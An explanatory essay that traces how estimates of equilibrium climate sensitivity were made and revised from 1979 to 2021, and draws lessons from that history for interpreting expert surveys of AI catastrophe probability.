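# What the history of climate sensitivity estimates teaches about estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

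## What is climate sensitivity, and what is an AI catastrophe probability?

Equilibrium climate sensitivity, or ECS, is how much the Earth's average surface temperature rises after the carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate settles. In 1979 a panel of American scientists put it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. Official assessments gave nearly the same range until 2021, although the science behind it changed greatly.

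An AI catastrophe probability is an expert's stated chance that artificial intelligence will cause a defined disaster by a given date. Researchers have gathered such figures in surveys since at least 2016, and people now cite them in arguments about how tightly governments should regulate AI. Like the climate range, these figures rest largely on expert judgment, because nobody can run the experiment. Climate scientists have made and revised such judgments in public for more than forty years. Their record is useful to readers of AI forecasts who keep in mind how different the two kinds of number are.

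### How much a doubling warms the planet

The Earth absorbs energy from the sun and sends energy back to space as infrared radiation. Extra carbon dioxide holds back some of that outgoing radiation, so for a time more energy arrives than leaves. Climate scientists call this initial imbalance a forcing and measure it in watts per square metre. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) estimates that doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre. The paper is a chapter of the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments.

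A warmer planet radiates more energy, so the surface warms until outgoing energy matches incoming energy again. If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would produce about 1.2°C of warming. Scientists hardly dispute this part, which the climate scientist Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate 'climate sensitivity'*, attributes to "simple physics". But warming also causes other changes, and some of these, called feedbacks, alter the energy balance again. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, which adds to the warming. Melting ice uncovers darker sea and land, which absorb more sunlight. The IPCC's current best estimate of ECS is 3°C, which implies that feedbacks account for about 1.8°C, more than the carbon dioxide does by itself.

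Most of the doubt about that extra warming comes from clouds. Low clouds tend to reflect sunlight and cool the surface, while high clouds tend to trap outgoing heat and warm it. Warming can change the height and extent of clouds and their mix of water and ice, as Allan, Arias and colleagues explain in *Frequently Asked Questions*, a plain-language companion to the same IPCC assessment. These processes happen on scales much smaller than a global climate model can represent, so models long disagreed about whether changes in clouds would amplify the warming or offset part of it.

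ECS is an artificial quantity. It assumes that carbon dioxide in the air doubles and then stays at that level for centuries. Real emissions don't follow that pattern, and they include other pollutants, some of which cool the planet. The definition also leaves out the response of the great ice sheets, which may take thousands of years, and any feedback that changes the amount of carbon dioxide itself. Even so, ECS became the usual shorthand for the severity of warming. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate in 1896. ECS has stayed useful because models with a high ECS project more warming from the same emissions. Regional changes in temperature, rainfall and extreme weather follow the global average fairly well in those models, so ECS also helps predict regional changes.

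A second measure, the transient climate response (TCR), comes closer to what people now alive will experience. It is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year for 70 years. TCR is lower than ECS, with a best estimate of 1.8°C, because the ocean is still taking up heat at that point. Some researchers have argued that TCR matters more for policy. Forster and colleagues found that uncertainty about ECS and TCR together is the main source of uncertainty in temperature projections for this century, at least under moderate or high emissions.

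The IPCC publishes its estimate of ECS as a range with a label that stands for a minimum probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In 2021 the IPCC gave 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range for ECS and 2 to 5°C as the very likely range. Because the labels set only a minimum, a group that is 70% sure of a range and a group that is 85% sure can both correctly call it likely, so two reports can give the same range and label even though their authors are not equally confident. A likely range can also leave up to a third of the probability outside it, and the part above the upper end matters most to anyone worried about the worst outcomes.

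### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Climate sensitivity is defined by a doubling of carbon dioxide, but AI catastrophe has no comparable standard definition. Each survey uses its own event and deadline, and these can differ widely, as they do in two questions from 2026.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, including cyberattacks, false information and the concentration of power. For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

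*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much higher threshold. The institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts, for the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel answered for 2030, 2050 and 2100. With roughly 8 billion people alive, the threshold is about 800 million deaths, some 800 times the death toll in the other survey. The panel also answered a question about a lesser event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A loss of just over $100 billion therefore counts as a catastrophe in the other survey but as a smaller-scale harm in this one.

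The probability can change greatly with the choice of event, even when the respondents and the date stay the same. The institute's median expert gave the lesser event a 62% chance by 2050. For the death of a tenth of humanity by that year, the median answer was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) included a question with no date. It asked researchers to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An answer of 5% for "extremely bad" is a probability given that such machines exist. For anyone who thinks they may never exist, the overall probability is lower than 5%, unless less capable AI could do the same damage.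 In conversation, people tend to call all these figures "P(doom)", which leaves out the event, the date and the assumption that give the number a definite meaning.

### Asking people who know

Expert elicitation means asking experts for probabilities. In structured elicitation, the organisers follow a fixed procedure and record the experts' reasons along with their numbers. Saeri and colleagues used one well-known version, the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the rest of the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own ratings. Climate scientists use elicitation too, and the IPCC advises its authors to consider formal methods when they must turn judgment into numbers.

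Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have already seen to pull their later estimates toward it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that estimates can stick to previous values more closely than the evidence justifies. They suggested that each author write down a personal assessment before the group discusses the question. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the published medians of one AI risk forecasting exercise can anchor the next.

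Deep uncertainty means that experts do not agree on the right model or on the probabilities. The IPCC's guidance covers a similar case, in which scientists understand a process poorly or cannot measure it. Authors should then describe the evidence and the degree of agreement without assigning a level of confidence. They should also not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know.

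Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI are only guesses, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a theory to calculate from. By contrast, an insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, and an astronomer can work out the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with a count of small impacts. There is also no way to identify the good guessers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods in use, points out that experts on AI systems have no track record of predicting human-level AI and that their answers shift with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues accept much of this but think AI researchers know the technology well enough to make educated guesses, which deserve a place among other evidence even though they are not a reliable guide to the truth. Their view seems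 right so long as readers treat the figures as a record of what informed people believe. Saeri and colleagues describe their own results this way, as a summary of belief that nobody has calibrated against real-world frequencies.

### A range for a quantity and the chance of an event

The climate sensitivity range is an interval for a fixed physical quantity. Governments can influence whether and how soon carbon dioxide doubles, but not how much warming a doubling causes. The strength of feedbacks does vary somewhat as the climate changes, which is one reason the formal definition of ECS specifies the preindustrial climate as the starting point. Given that starting point, ECS has a single value. Every estimate since 1979 has been of this value, and new evidence about past climates or present clouds can bring the estimates closer to it.

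An AI catastrophe probability is the probability of an event that people can prevent. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 risks twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and then assuming that they adopt pragmatic safeguards. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under the first assumption, but only five stayed above 10% under the second. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some forecasters doubted that any disaster would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, because they expected earlier and smaller accidents to lead to protective rules. These forecasts depend partly on what governments and companies will do, and some people in those organizations read them. If an alarming estimate leads to better safeguards, it lowers the risk it describes, whereas an estimate of ECS does not change ECS.

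The two kinds of estimate also differ in how they can be checked later. If ECS turned out to be 5°C, the 1979 range would have been wrong. But suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, either estimate may still have been right.

The width of the climate range therefore has no direct counterpart in a figure such as 5%. The range is wide because scientists are unsure of a temperature, while the 5% already expresses doubt about whether a catastrophe will happen. The 5% shouldn't be read as more precise than "1.5 to 4.5°C" just because it is a single number. There are two other places to look for doubt that corresponds to the width of the range.

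Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, considers it effectively zero. Those are extreme cases, but in a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, even the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100. The upper figure is 48 times the lower one, whereas the top of the old climate sensitivity range is three times the bottom.

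An expert may also be unsure about the probability itself, saying 5% but adding that 1% or 15% would be nearly as easy to defend. Most surveys record only the 5%, yet this uncertainty may be as large as the disagreement between experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts about AI progress in general.

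This second kind of doubt affects what a reader can learn from an estimate that doesn't change. Suppose an expert thinks that one of two accounts of AI development is correct but cannot choose between them. One implies a 1% risk and the other 9%, so the expert reports 5%. Ten years of research then show that both accounts were mistaken and that a third, much better supported, implies 5%. The expert has learned a great deal, but the published figure is the same. It could also have stayed the same because no useful evidence came in, because AI systems grew more dangerous while safeguards improved at the same pace, or because the expert looked up the old answer and saw no strong reason to depart from it. A reader who sees only the published figure cannot tell these four histories apart. The climate sensitivity range held for about four decades, and its makers left enough records for us to examine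 what a reader should infer when a published estimate stays the same for that long.

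## How has the climate sensitivity range moved since 1979?

### Five model runs and two margins

In July 1979 President Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale. Some scientists warned that these fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the existing mix, and the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how solid the climate research was. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that month at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. According to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), Charney had so little time that he limited the study to how well anyone could estimate the effect of rising carbon dioxide on the climate.

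Charney, Arakawa and colleagues based their climate sensitivity estimate in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* mainly on five runs of three-dimensional climate models. Three came from Syukuro Manabe's group at a US government laboratory in Princeton, and two from James Hansen's group at NASA. Only one of the five had been published. Doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2°C in one of Manabe's runs and about 3°C in the other two. In Hansen's runs, it warmed the surface by 3.5°C and 3.9°C.

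The panel then considered whether each model was likely to overestimate or underestimate the warming. In Hansen's model, storm clouds carried moisture too high into the atmosphere, and snow and ice reached too far toward the equator. Both faults would exaggerate the warming. Manabe's model let too little moisture rise, and in two of the runs it had too little snow and ice. The panel therefore treated Hansen's results as a rough upper bound and Manabe's as a rough lower bound. It settled on 3.5°C and 2°C, the figures from the only two runs that had seasons and an ocean able to store heat.

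Finally the panel added a margin of 0.5°C at the bottom, because it had found no evidence that low or middle clouds would do much to reduce the warming, and 1°C at the top, because it was less sure about high clouds. The result was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C, close to the average of the five runs. Charney and colleagues described their bounds as "at best informed guesses". People often tell a simpler version, in which the models gave 2 and 4°C and the panel added half a degree on either side. That version gives the same range but leaves out the panel's reasons for treating the two ends differently.

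They also made a simpler calculation, which uses one equation:

ΔT = ΔQ / λ

Here ΔT is the eventual warming, ΔQ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which the panel put at 4 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra energy the planet sheds for each degree it warms. Without feedbacks, λ is about 4, so the warming is 1°C. Extra water vapour cuts λ to about 2, which doubles the warming. Melting snow and ice reduce λ further, to about 1.7, which raises the warming to 2.4°C. The panel thought this value of λ could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction, so the warming could be anywhere from 1.6 to about 4.5°C.

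That range nearly matches the one from the big models, although its central value is lower. It also extends further above the central value than below it. Overestimating or underestimating λ by the same amount moves the result by different amounts, 0.8°C down or about 2°C up, because sensitivity is calculated by dividing by λ and so changes faster when λ is small. The panel's headline range of 3°C plus or minus 1.5°C is symmetric.

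The panel never gave the probability that the true value lay inside its range. Its summary calls the 1.5°C a "probable error". Statisticians once used that term for a band with even odds of containing the true value, but the panel did not define it, and elsewhere wrote that it believed the warming "will be" in the range. A reader could conclude that the true value had a 50% chance of being in the range or that it was almost certain to be.

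Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, praise the panel for closely examining what the models left out rather than taking their results at face value. At the time, however, the academy's own Climate Research Board complained about "hurried and irregular procedures" (quoted by Nierenberg and colleagues). The board also disliked seeing outsiders treat the study as its formal position.

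### The American reviews of 1982 and 1983

A second panel reviewed the same question in 1981 and published its findings as the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982). Joseph Smagorinsky, the director of Manabe's laboratory, chaired the panel, and its members included Manabe and Hansen, whose models had produced the range they were now helping to review.

Two recent studies had found much less warming than the Charney panel. Smagorinsky's panel discussed them at length and rejected them, mainly because the studies considered only the energy balance of the surface and so missed feedbacks that work through the whole atmosphere. The scientists who did those studies read the draft and were not persuaded. The panel found nothing new that called for a substantial change to Charney's estimate. It kept his range even though it thought it was too early to draw any conclusion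 about how clouds affect climate sensitivity, which was the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate.

Congress had meanwhile ordered a broader study, which became the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983). Its climate chapter, Smagorinsky's *Effects on Climate*, reprinted both panels' conclusions and added an epilogue. He wrote that the range represented the two panels' best judgment about a small number of model experiments, which were not independent because they shared the same physical assumptions. Two new simulations had fallen within or very near the range. But the stated uncertainty came mainly from the spread between models, and an error common to all the models would not show up in that spread. He called on climate modellers to develop objective confidence limits.

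The summary of the same 1983 report described warming at the lower end of 1.5 to 4.5°C as more probable, based on the temperature record. Three historians, Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell, later accused the study's chairman, William Nierenberg, of inserting this judgment without evidence. In an article defending the chairman, Nicolas Nierenberg and colleagues instead attribute it to Gunter Weller's group, which wrote the chapter on detecting climate change. Nicolas Nierenberg represents the Nierenberg Foundation, but in the 1983 report itself, Smagorinsky also credits Weller's group with the finding.

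Weller's group estimated sensitivity from the warming that had already happened. How much of that warming carbon dioxide could explain depended on its preindustrial concentration, which nobody knew well. In 1979 the concentration was about 334 parts per million. If it had started at 300, the rise had produced only about 15% of the effect of a doubling, so even a small observed warming could fit a sensitivity as high as 4.5°C. If it had started at 265, the rise had produced about a third of that effect, and the same warming implied a much lower sensitivity. The group concluded that with a starting level well below 300, sensitivity had to be below about 3°C. Another member of the committee thought the level could have been as low as 265.

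The argument was reasonable, but it depended on two conditions that the group itself stated. One was the low starting level, and the figure used today, 280, lies between the low and high figures. The other was that nothing else had affected the temperature. Researchers now think that aerosols, tiny airborne particles largely from pollution, had been offsetting part of the warming. In any case, the committee had changed its view of which values were likely but kept the same range.

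### From Villach to the IPCC

In October 1985, two United Nations agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions held a conference in Villach, Austria, for scientists from many countries. In their closing statement, the scientists repeated the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and said they could not exclude values outside it. The background review for the meeting reportedly gave a wider range. An early IPCC volume credited Villach and the meetings after it with laying the foundation for later international work on climate change.

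Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. The models it reviewed gave sensitivities from 1.9 to 5.2°C. The IPCC kept the old range and chose 2.5°C as a best guess, mainly so that it could use a single number to calculate the warming from different emission scenarios. In its chapter on detection, the IPCC wrote that earlier reviews had found "no convincing observational evidence" that the range from the models was wrong. This was weak support for the range because, as Weller's group had shown, the same temperature record could fit a high sensitivity or a low one, depending on what else had affected temperatures.

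In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC charted all its estimates since the Charney report and the evidence it considered for each. The table gives the IPCC's figures in order. "Very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%, and "extremely unlikely" means at most 5%.

| IPCC report | Range | Best estimate | Stated probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None | Climate models, compared with observed warming |
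| 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None | Mostly climate models |
| 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Likely | Mostly climate models |
| 2007 | 2–4.5°C | About 3°C | Likely; very unlikely below 1.5°C | Models, observed warming, past climates |
| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Likely; extremely unlikely below 1°C, very unlikely above 6°C | Models, past climates, longer records of air and ocean temperature |
| 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | Likely; very likely 2–5°C | Physics of feedbacks, observed warming, past climates |

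The best estimate moved more often than the range. It fell from Charney's 3°C to 2.5°C, returned to 3°C, was dropped and was later reinstated. The IPCC also attached a probability to Charney's range by calling it "likely". Sherwood and Forest point out that this gave the range a clearer meaning while its figures stayed the same.

### The low end rises in 2007 and falls back in 2013

Until about 2000, nearly every estimate of ECS came from a climate model. Researchers then began to calculate ECS from measured warming, using the same energy balance as Charney's simple equation. They subtract the energy still going into the ocean from the forcing to date, then divide the remainder by the warming so far to get λ. Dividing 4 watts per square metre by λ gives ECS.

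Suppose, to use round numbers, that the world has warmed by 0.8°C under a forcing of 2 watts per square metre, and that 0.6 of those watts are still heating the ocean. The remaining 1.4 watts, divided by 0.8, give a λ of 1.75 and an ECS of 2.3°C. If aerosols have cooled the planet more than scientists assumed, and the true forcing is only 1.5 watts, the same warming implies an ECS of about 3.6°C. Because aerosol cooling is hard to measure, the method can give very different answers even when the temperature data are good.

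By 2007 the IPCC could consider estimates from observed warming alongside evidence from past climates and a newer generation of models. It judged the observed changes hard to reconcile with a very low sensitivity and concluded that ECS was very likely above 1.5°C. It raised the bottom of the likely range to 2°C and left the top at 4.5°C, but warned that it could not exclude substantially higher values. The studies of observed warming pointed to a most likely value between 2 and 3°C, according to a passage of the 2007 report that Nierenberg and colleagues quote, but the IPCC also took account of the models and chose about 3°C as its best estimate.

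In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of the range back to 1.5°C, citing improved understanding, longer records of air and ocean temperature, and new estimates of forcing. Hausfather links the change partly to a growing gap between methods. Models and studies of past climates rarely gave values below 2°C, but calculations from the temperature record often did. In a prominent 2013 paper, Alexander Otto and 16 colleagues used the temperature record to estimate ECS at 2°C, with a range of 1.2 to 3.9°C. The models in that year's IPCC report gave values from 2.1 to 4.7°C, with an average of about 3°C.

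The 2013 report gave no best estimate, citing a lack of agreement on a value across lines of evidence and individual studies. An average across the methods would have fallen somewhere between 2 and 3°C, but it would have hidden the disagreement. Omitting a best estimate showed readers that the lines of evidence no longer agreed, which they could not have learned from the range alone, since it was again 1.5 to 4.5°C.

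Hausfather describes several later studies which found that sensitivity estimates based on the temperature record tend to be too low, partly because some of the feedbacks that amplify warming take a long time to appear. The 2013 report reasonably gave weight to the newest observations, but the method for interpreting them had a bias that few people understood at the time. The 2007 range was closer to the current one than the 2013 range that replaced it.

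### The ranges of 2021

In 1979, Charney's panel started from climate model results and adjusted them by judgment. In 2021, the IPCC showed the latest models' ECS values only for comparison and did not use them directly as a line of evidence. Those values had spread out since the previous report. About 35% of the new models had an ECS above 4.5°C, according to Hausfather, and some of those with the highest values reproduced past temperatures poorly. Under the older approach, the IPCC might well have had to widen its range. Instead it narrowed the range, largely following a 2020 review led by the climate scientist Steven Sherwood that combined the other evidence in a single calculation.

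The best estimate in 2021 was the same as Charney's in 1979. The 2021 likely range, 2.5 to 4°C, is half as wide as Charney's range. The very likely range, 2 to 5°C, is as wide as Charney's but half a degree higher. How much the estimate has narrowed depends on which of the two 2021 ranges should be compared with Charney's, and that depends on how confident Charney's panel was in its range.

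## Why did the range stay the same for so long?

Charney's panel chose its range in 1979 after five days' work. In 2013, after three more decades of research, the IPCC gave the same range. Some researchers who study science and policy think it lasted because scientists and governments came to depend on it. Two earth scientists have blamed the mathematics of climate feedbacks, in which a small uncertainty about the feedbacks produces a large uncertainty about warming. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler thinks the 1979 range was far too narrow given what was known then, so keeping it hid a great deal of progress.

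### A steady number with several meanings

In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs, Josée van Eijndhoven, Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne asked how the official estimate of climate sensitivity could stay at 1.5 to 4.5°C while the research behind it changed so much. They compared the assessments published since 1979 and drew on interviews with scientists. They concluded that scientists had kept the same range but changed what it meant.

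Scientists sometimes presented the range as the spread of results from different climate models, and sometimes as a confidence interval, which has a stated probability of containing the true value. They also described it as expert judgment about which values were plausible after allowing for what the models left out.

The same evidence can give a different range depending on what the range means. Suppose a new model produces a warming of 5.2°C, higher than any earlier model's. If the range is the spread between models, it grows, and no new result can ever shrink it. If the range is a confidence interval, it might narrow, because there is more evidence. If the range is the experts' judgment, they might leave it alone because they distrust the new model. Until someone settles which meaning applies, a committee can nearly always find a reasonable case for the old figures.

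In 1990, the IPCC kept the old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C although its models gave 1.9 to 5.2°C. If it had simply been reporting the spread of model results, it would have raised both ends. The label "likely", added in 2001, turned the range into a kind of confidence interval. Charney's panel had already mixed a model spread with a confidence interval by adjusting model results and calling the outcome a "probable error".

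Van der Sluijs and colleagues call the range an anchoring device, an agreed figure that keeps scientists and policymakers working together while its meaning shifts. Climate modellers, researchers who studied the effects of warming and officials who drafted policy could all use it without agreeing on exactly what it was. A new range would have forced many of them to redo their work and explain the change. They describe the result as an unspoken social contract, which could arise without anyone planning it or acting in bad faith.

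Lahn's *Boundary Objects* classes climate sensitivity as a boundary object, a sociological term for something that different groups can work with together without agreeing on its precise meaning. Climate modellers first used the response to doubled carbon dioxide to compare their models. Assessment reports then used it as shorthand for how much warming to expect. In 1995 the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, presented the 1.5 to 4.5°C range to governments in Berlin, at the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention. By then people were treating sensitivity as a measurable property of the climate, which led policymakers to ask scientists for better estimates.

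Lahn also describes a set of figures that lost their authority. In 2007 the IPCC published the emission cuts that developed countries would need to make to keep warming below 2°C, and negotiators at first accepted the numbers as common ground. Some of the scientists behind them later worked out cuts for developing countries too, and critics then attacked the figures as unfair. The climate sensitivity range probably lasted longer partly because it does not specify how much any country should cut its emissions.

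An unchanged range can also hide disagreement. Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) later argued that the main weakness of the IPCC's search for consensus was that it gave little attention to scientific and political dissent. A reader who saw the same range in every report could not tell how many scientists would have chosen a different one.

An anchoring device is a social arrangement that scientists could maintain knowingly, whereas psychological anchoring affects individuals, often without their noticing. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (US Climate Change Science Program, 2008) describes a well-known demonstration. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed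 on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. If a number from a wheel can influence people this much, a range that respected colleagues have endorsed for years could easily influence a committee. But the old range, unlike the wheel, contained evidence about the answer, so a sensible committee should have given it some weight.

*Anchoring Devices* shows convincingly that scientists reinterpreted the range, but not that a committee with no earlier range to start from would have reached a different one in 1990 or 1995.

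### Small errors in feedbacks, large errors in warming

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, looked for a reason in the climate system itself. Without feedbacks, doubled carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks add to that, and the added warming sets off more feedbacks in turn. Suppose each degree adds another 0.65°C in this way. The first 1.2°C adds 0.78°C, which adds 0.51°C, which adds 0.33°C, and so on. If f stands for the fraction added each time, the total is

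warming = 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + f³ + …) = 1.2 / (1 − f)

The fraction f, called the feedback factor, is also the share of the final warming that comes from feedbacks. If f is 0.65, the final warming is 3.4°C, and feedbacks supply 2.2°C of it, or 65%. The formula is another form of Charney's simple equation, because 1 − f is his λ divided by the value λ would have without feedbacks.

Nobody knows f exactly. Roe and Baker illustrated the problem with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which are typical of the results from climate models. If the possible values follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average, here between 0.52 and 0.78. The formula turns those limits into warming as follows:

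- f = 0.52 gives 1.2 / 0.48 = 2.5°C
- f = 0.65 gives 1.2 / 0.35 = 3.4°C
- f = 0.78 gives 1.2 / 0.22 = 5.5°C

The steps in f are equal, but the lower one reduces the warming by about 0.9°C and the upper one increases it by about 2°C, the same lopsidedness as in Charney's equation. Warming climbs steeply as f approaches 1, and an f of 0.9 would give 12°C. This creates a long tail of small probabilities at high temperatures. The tail matters for policy because damage rises faster than temperature. Wagner and Zeckhauser point out in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty* that this uncertainty makes the expected cost of climate change higher than it would be if scientists knew that sensitivity was close to 3°C.

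Halving the standard deviation to 0.065 would put f between 0.585 and 0.715, and the warming between 2.9 and 4.2°C. That would be a large gain, but hard to achieve. In one of the two sets of models that Roe and Baker drew on, the standard deviation was 0.12 for clouds, 0.04 for water vapour and the related change in temperature with height, and 0.02 for snow and ice. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the total is the square root of 0.12² + 0.04² + 0.02², or 0.13. To halve that total by studying clouds alone, scientists would have to cut the cloud error from 0.12 to less than 0.05.

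Roe and Baker concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding feedbacks would not much narrow the range of climate sensitivity, and expected the next IPCC range to be similar to the one from 2007. *Call Off the Quest* (2007), a commentary, appeared in the same issue of *Science* as their paper.

Their pessimism rested largely on their finding that the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the IPCC's range, hardly depends on how well scientists know f. The table compares that probability with other measures of uncertainty, all calculated from their formula with the average f fixed at 0.65. The last column includes the cases in which f reaches 1 and the formula gives no finite warming.

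| Standard deviation of f | Warming within one standard deviation | Chance of 4.5–8°C | Chance above 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2–8.0°C | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.5–5.5°C | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.7–4.8°C | 18% | 2% |
| 0.065 | 2.9–4.2°C | 10% | 0.1% |

When the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the chance of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C stays at 18%, as Roe and Baker found. About as much probability enters that interval from above 8°C as leaves it for the middle of the distribution. But the range in the second column shrinks from almost 6°C wide to about 2°C. The IPCC's likely range is much closer to the second column than to the third, since it too is meant to hold roughly the central two-thirds of the probability, so progress on feedbacks should have narrowed it.

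The formula explains well why the range was wide and why its upper end was so far from the middle, but it explains much less about why the range did not change. Each value of f corresponds to exactly one value of warming, so if the likely range for warming stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C, the likely range for f stayed at 0.20 to 0.73. There must be another reason scientists did not narrow the range for f.

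The low end of the range is one exception. Official ranges have moved in steps of half a degree. To raise the bottom of the range from 1.5°C to a figure that rounds to 2°C, scientists had to raise the lower limit of f from 0.20 to about 0.31, so they could have made a lot of progress without changing the published figure. At the top, lowering the limit of f by less than 0.02 is enough to bring 4.5°C down to a figure that rounds to 4°C. The formula could therefore have hidden progress at the bottom of the range, but it should have magnified progress at the top, where people usually apply it.

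### The assumed bell curve

Critics of the long tail have focused on the assumptions that produce it. A bell curve never reaches zero, so it always gives some probability to values of f at or above 1, which would mean runaway warming. That probability is 0.4% with a standard deviation of 0.13 and 4% with a standard deviation of 0.20. Roe and Baker called such values unphysical and acknowledged that the extreme tail follows from their choice of curve. But they reported that the chance of warming just above the IPCC's range still changed little with the error in f when they used a curve with no extreme tail.

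Roe and Baker also assumed that f stays the same as the planet warms. When they allowed for some of the ways it might change, the effect was like lowering f by 0.01 or 0.02. Removing the lopsidedness completely would take changes about 25 times as large. Other interactions between feedbacks could add to the uncertainty. These interactions are much harder to measure, so Roe and Baker suspected there might be a practical limit to how well anyone could predict climate sensitivity.

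James Annan and Julia Hargreaves criticized a related assumption, in work that *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011) quotes at length. Many studies combined their data with a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before looking at the data, and the prior often treated every value of climate sensitivity as equally likely. Such a prior can favor high values. If every value from 0 to 10°C is equally likely, there is a 55% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C before any data are considered, and weak data will not reduce that chance much. Using assumptions they considered reasonable, Annan and Hargreaves found a 95% chance that sensitivity was below about 4°C.

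Roe and Baker's method makes a different assumption, equivalent to starting with every value of f equally likely, so the criticism does not apply to it directly. But the criticism shows how much the tail depends on choices that the data cannot settle. The 95% limit of Roe and Baker's illustrative curve is about 8.8°C, more than twice Annan and Hargreaves's figure. The IPCC's very likely range in 2021 ended at 5°C, much closer to Annan and Hargreaves's figure. Annan also criticised the IPCC for keeping the long tail. By 2013, according to dana1981 (2013), a writer for the website Skeptical Science, Annan thought a sensitivity slightly under 2°C more plausible than anything above 4.5°C.

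### Was the 1979 range too narrow?

Dessler told Hausfather that the uncertainty in the Charney report was "way, way too small". In 1979 scientists had few lines of evidence and did not realise how much they were missing. Learning more about the climate reduced their uncertainty, but they also got better at judging how uncertain they ought to be, which widened the range again, so it stayed roughly the same. Dessler suspected that by 2018 the published range had become too wide.

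Scientists in other fields have often made the mistake that Dessler describes. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted 2002) compares the published error margins of physical constants with later, better measurements. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by only 0.6%, but that was three times the standard deviation he had reported. The error came from a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Until 1973, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well, but later ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations.

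Such errors were common. On the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson gives some of Henrion and Fischhoff's counts. Out of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Some of Hanson's readers suggested that journals might prefer surprising results, which would make error margins look worse than they are. Hanson replied that physicists publish almost all their measurements of this kind.

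Recommended values did no better, although the committees that issue them try to allow for every source of error. According to the CCSP review, for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the recommended speed of light differed from today's accepted value by more than one standard deviation. A margin of one standard deviation either way should include the true value about two-thirds of the time. The review also summarises laboratory studies in which people gave probability ranges for well-known quantities. The true values should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but they did so 5 to 50% of the time.

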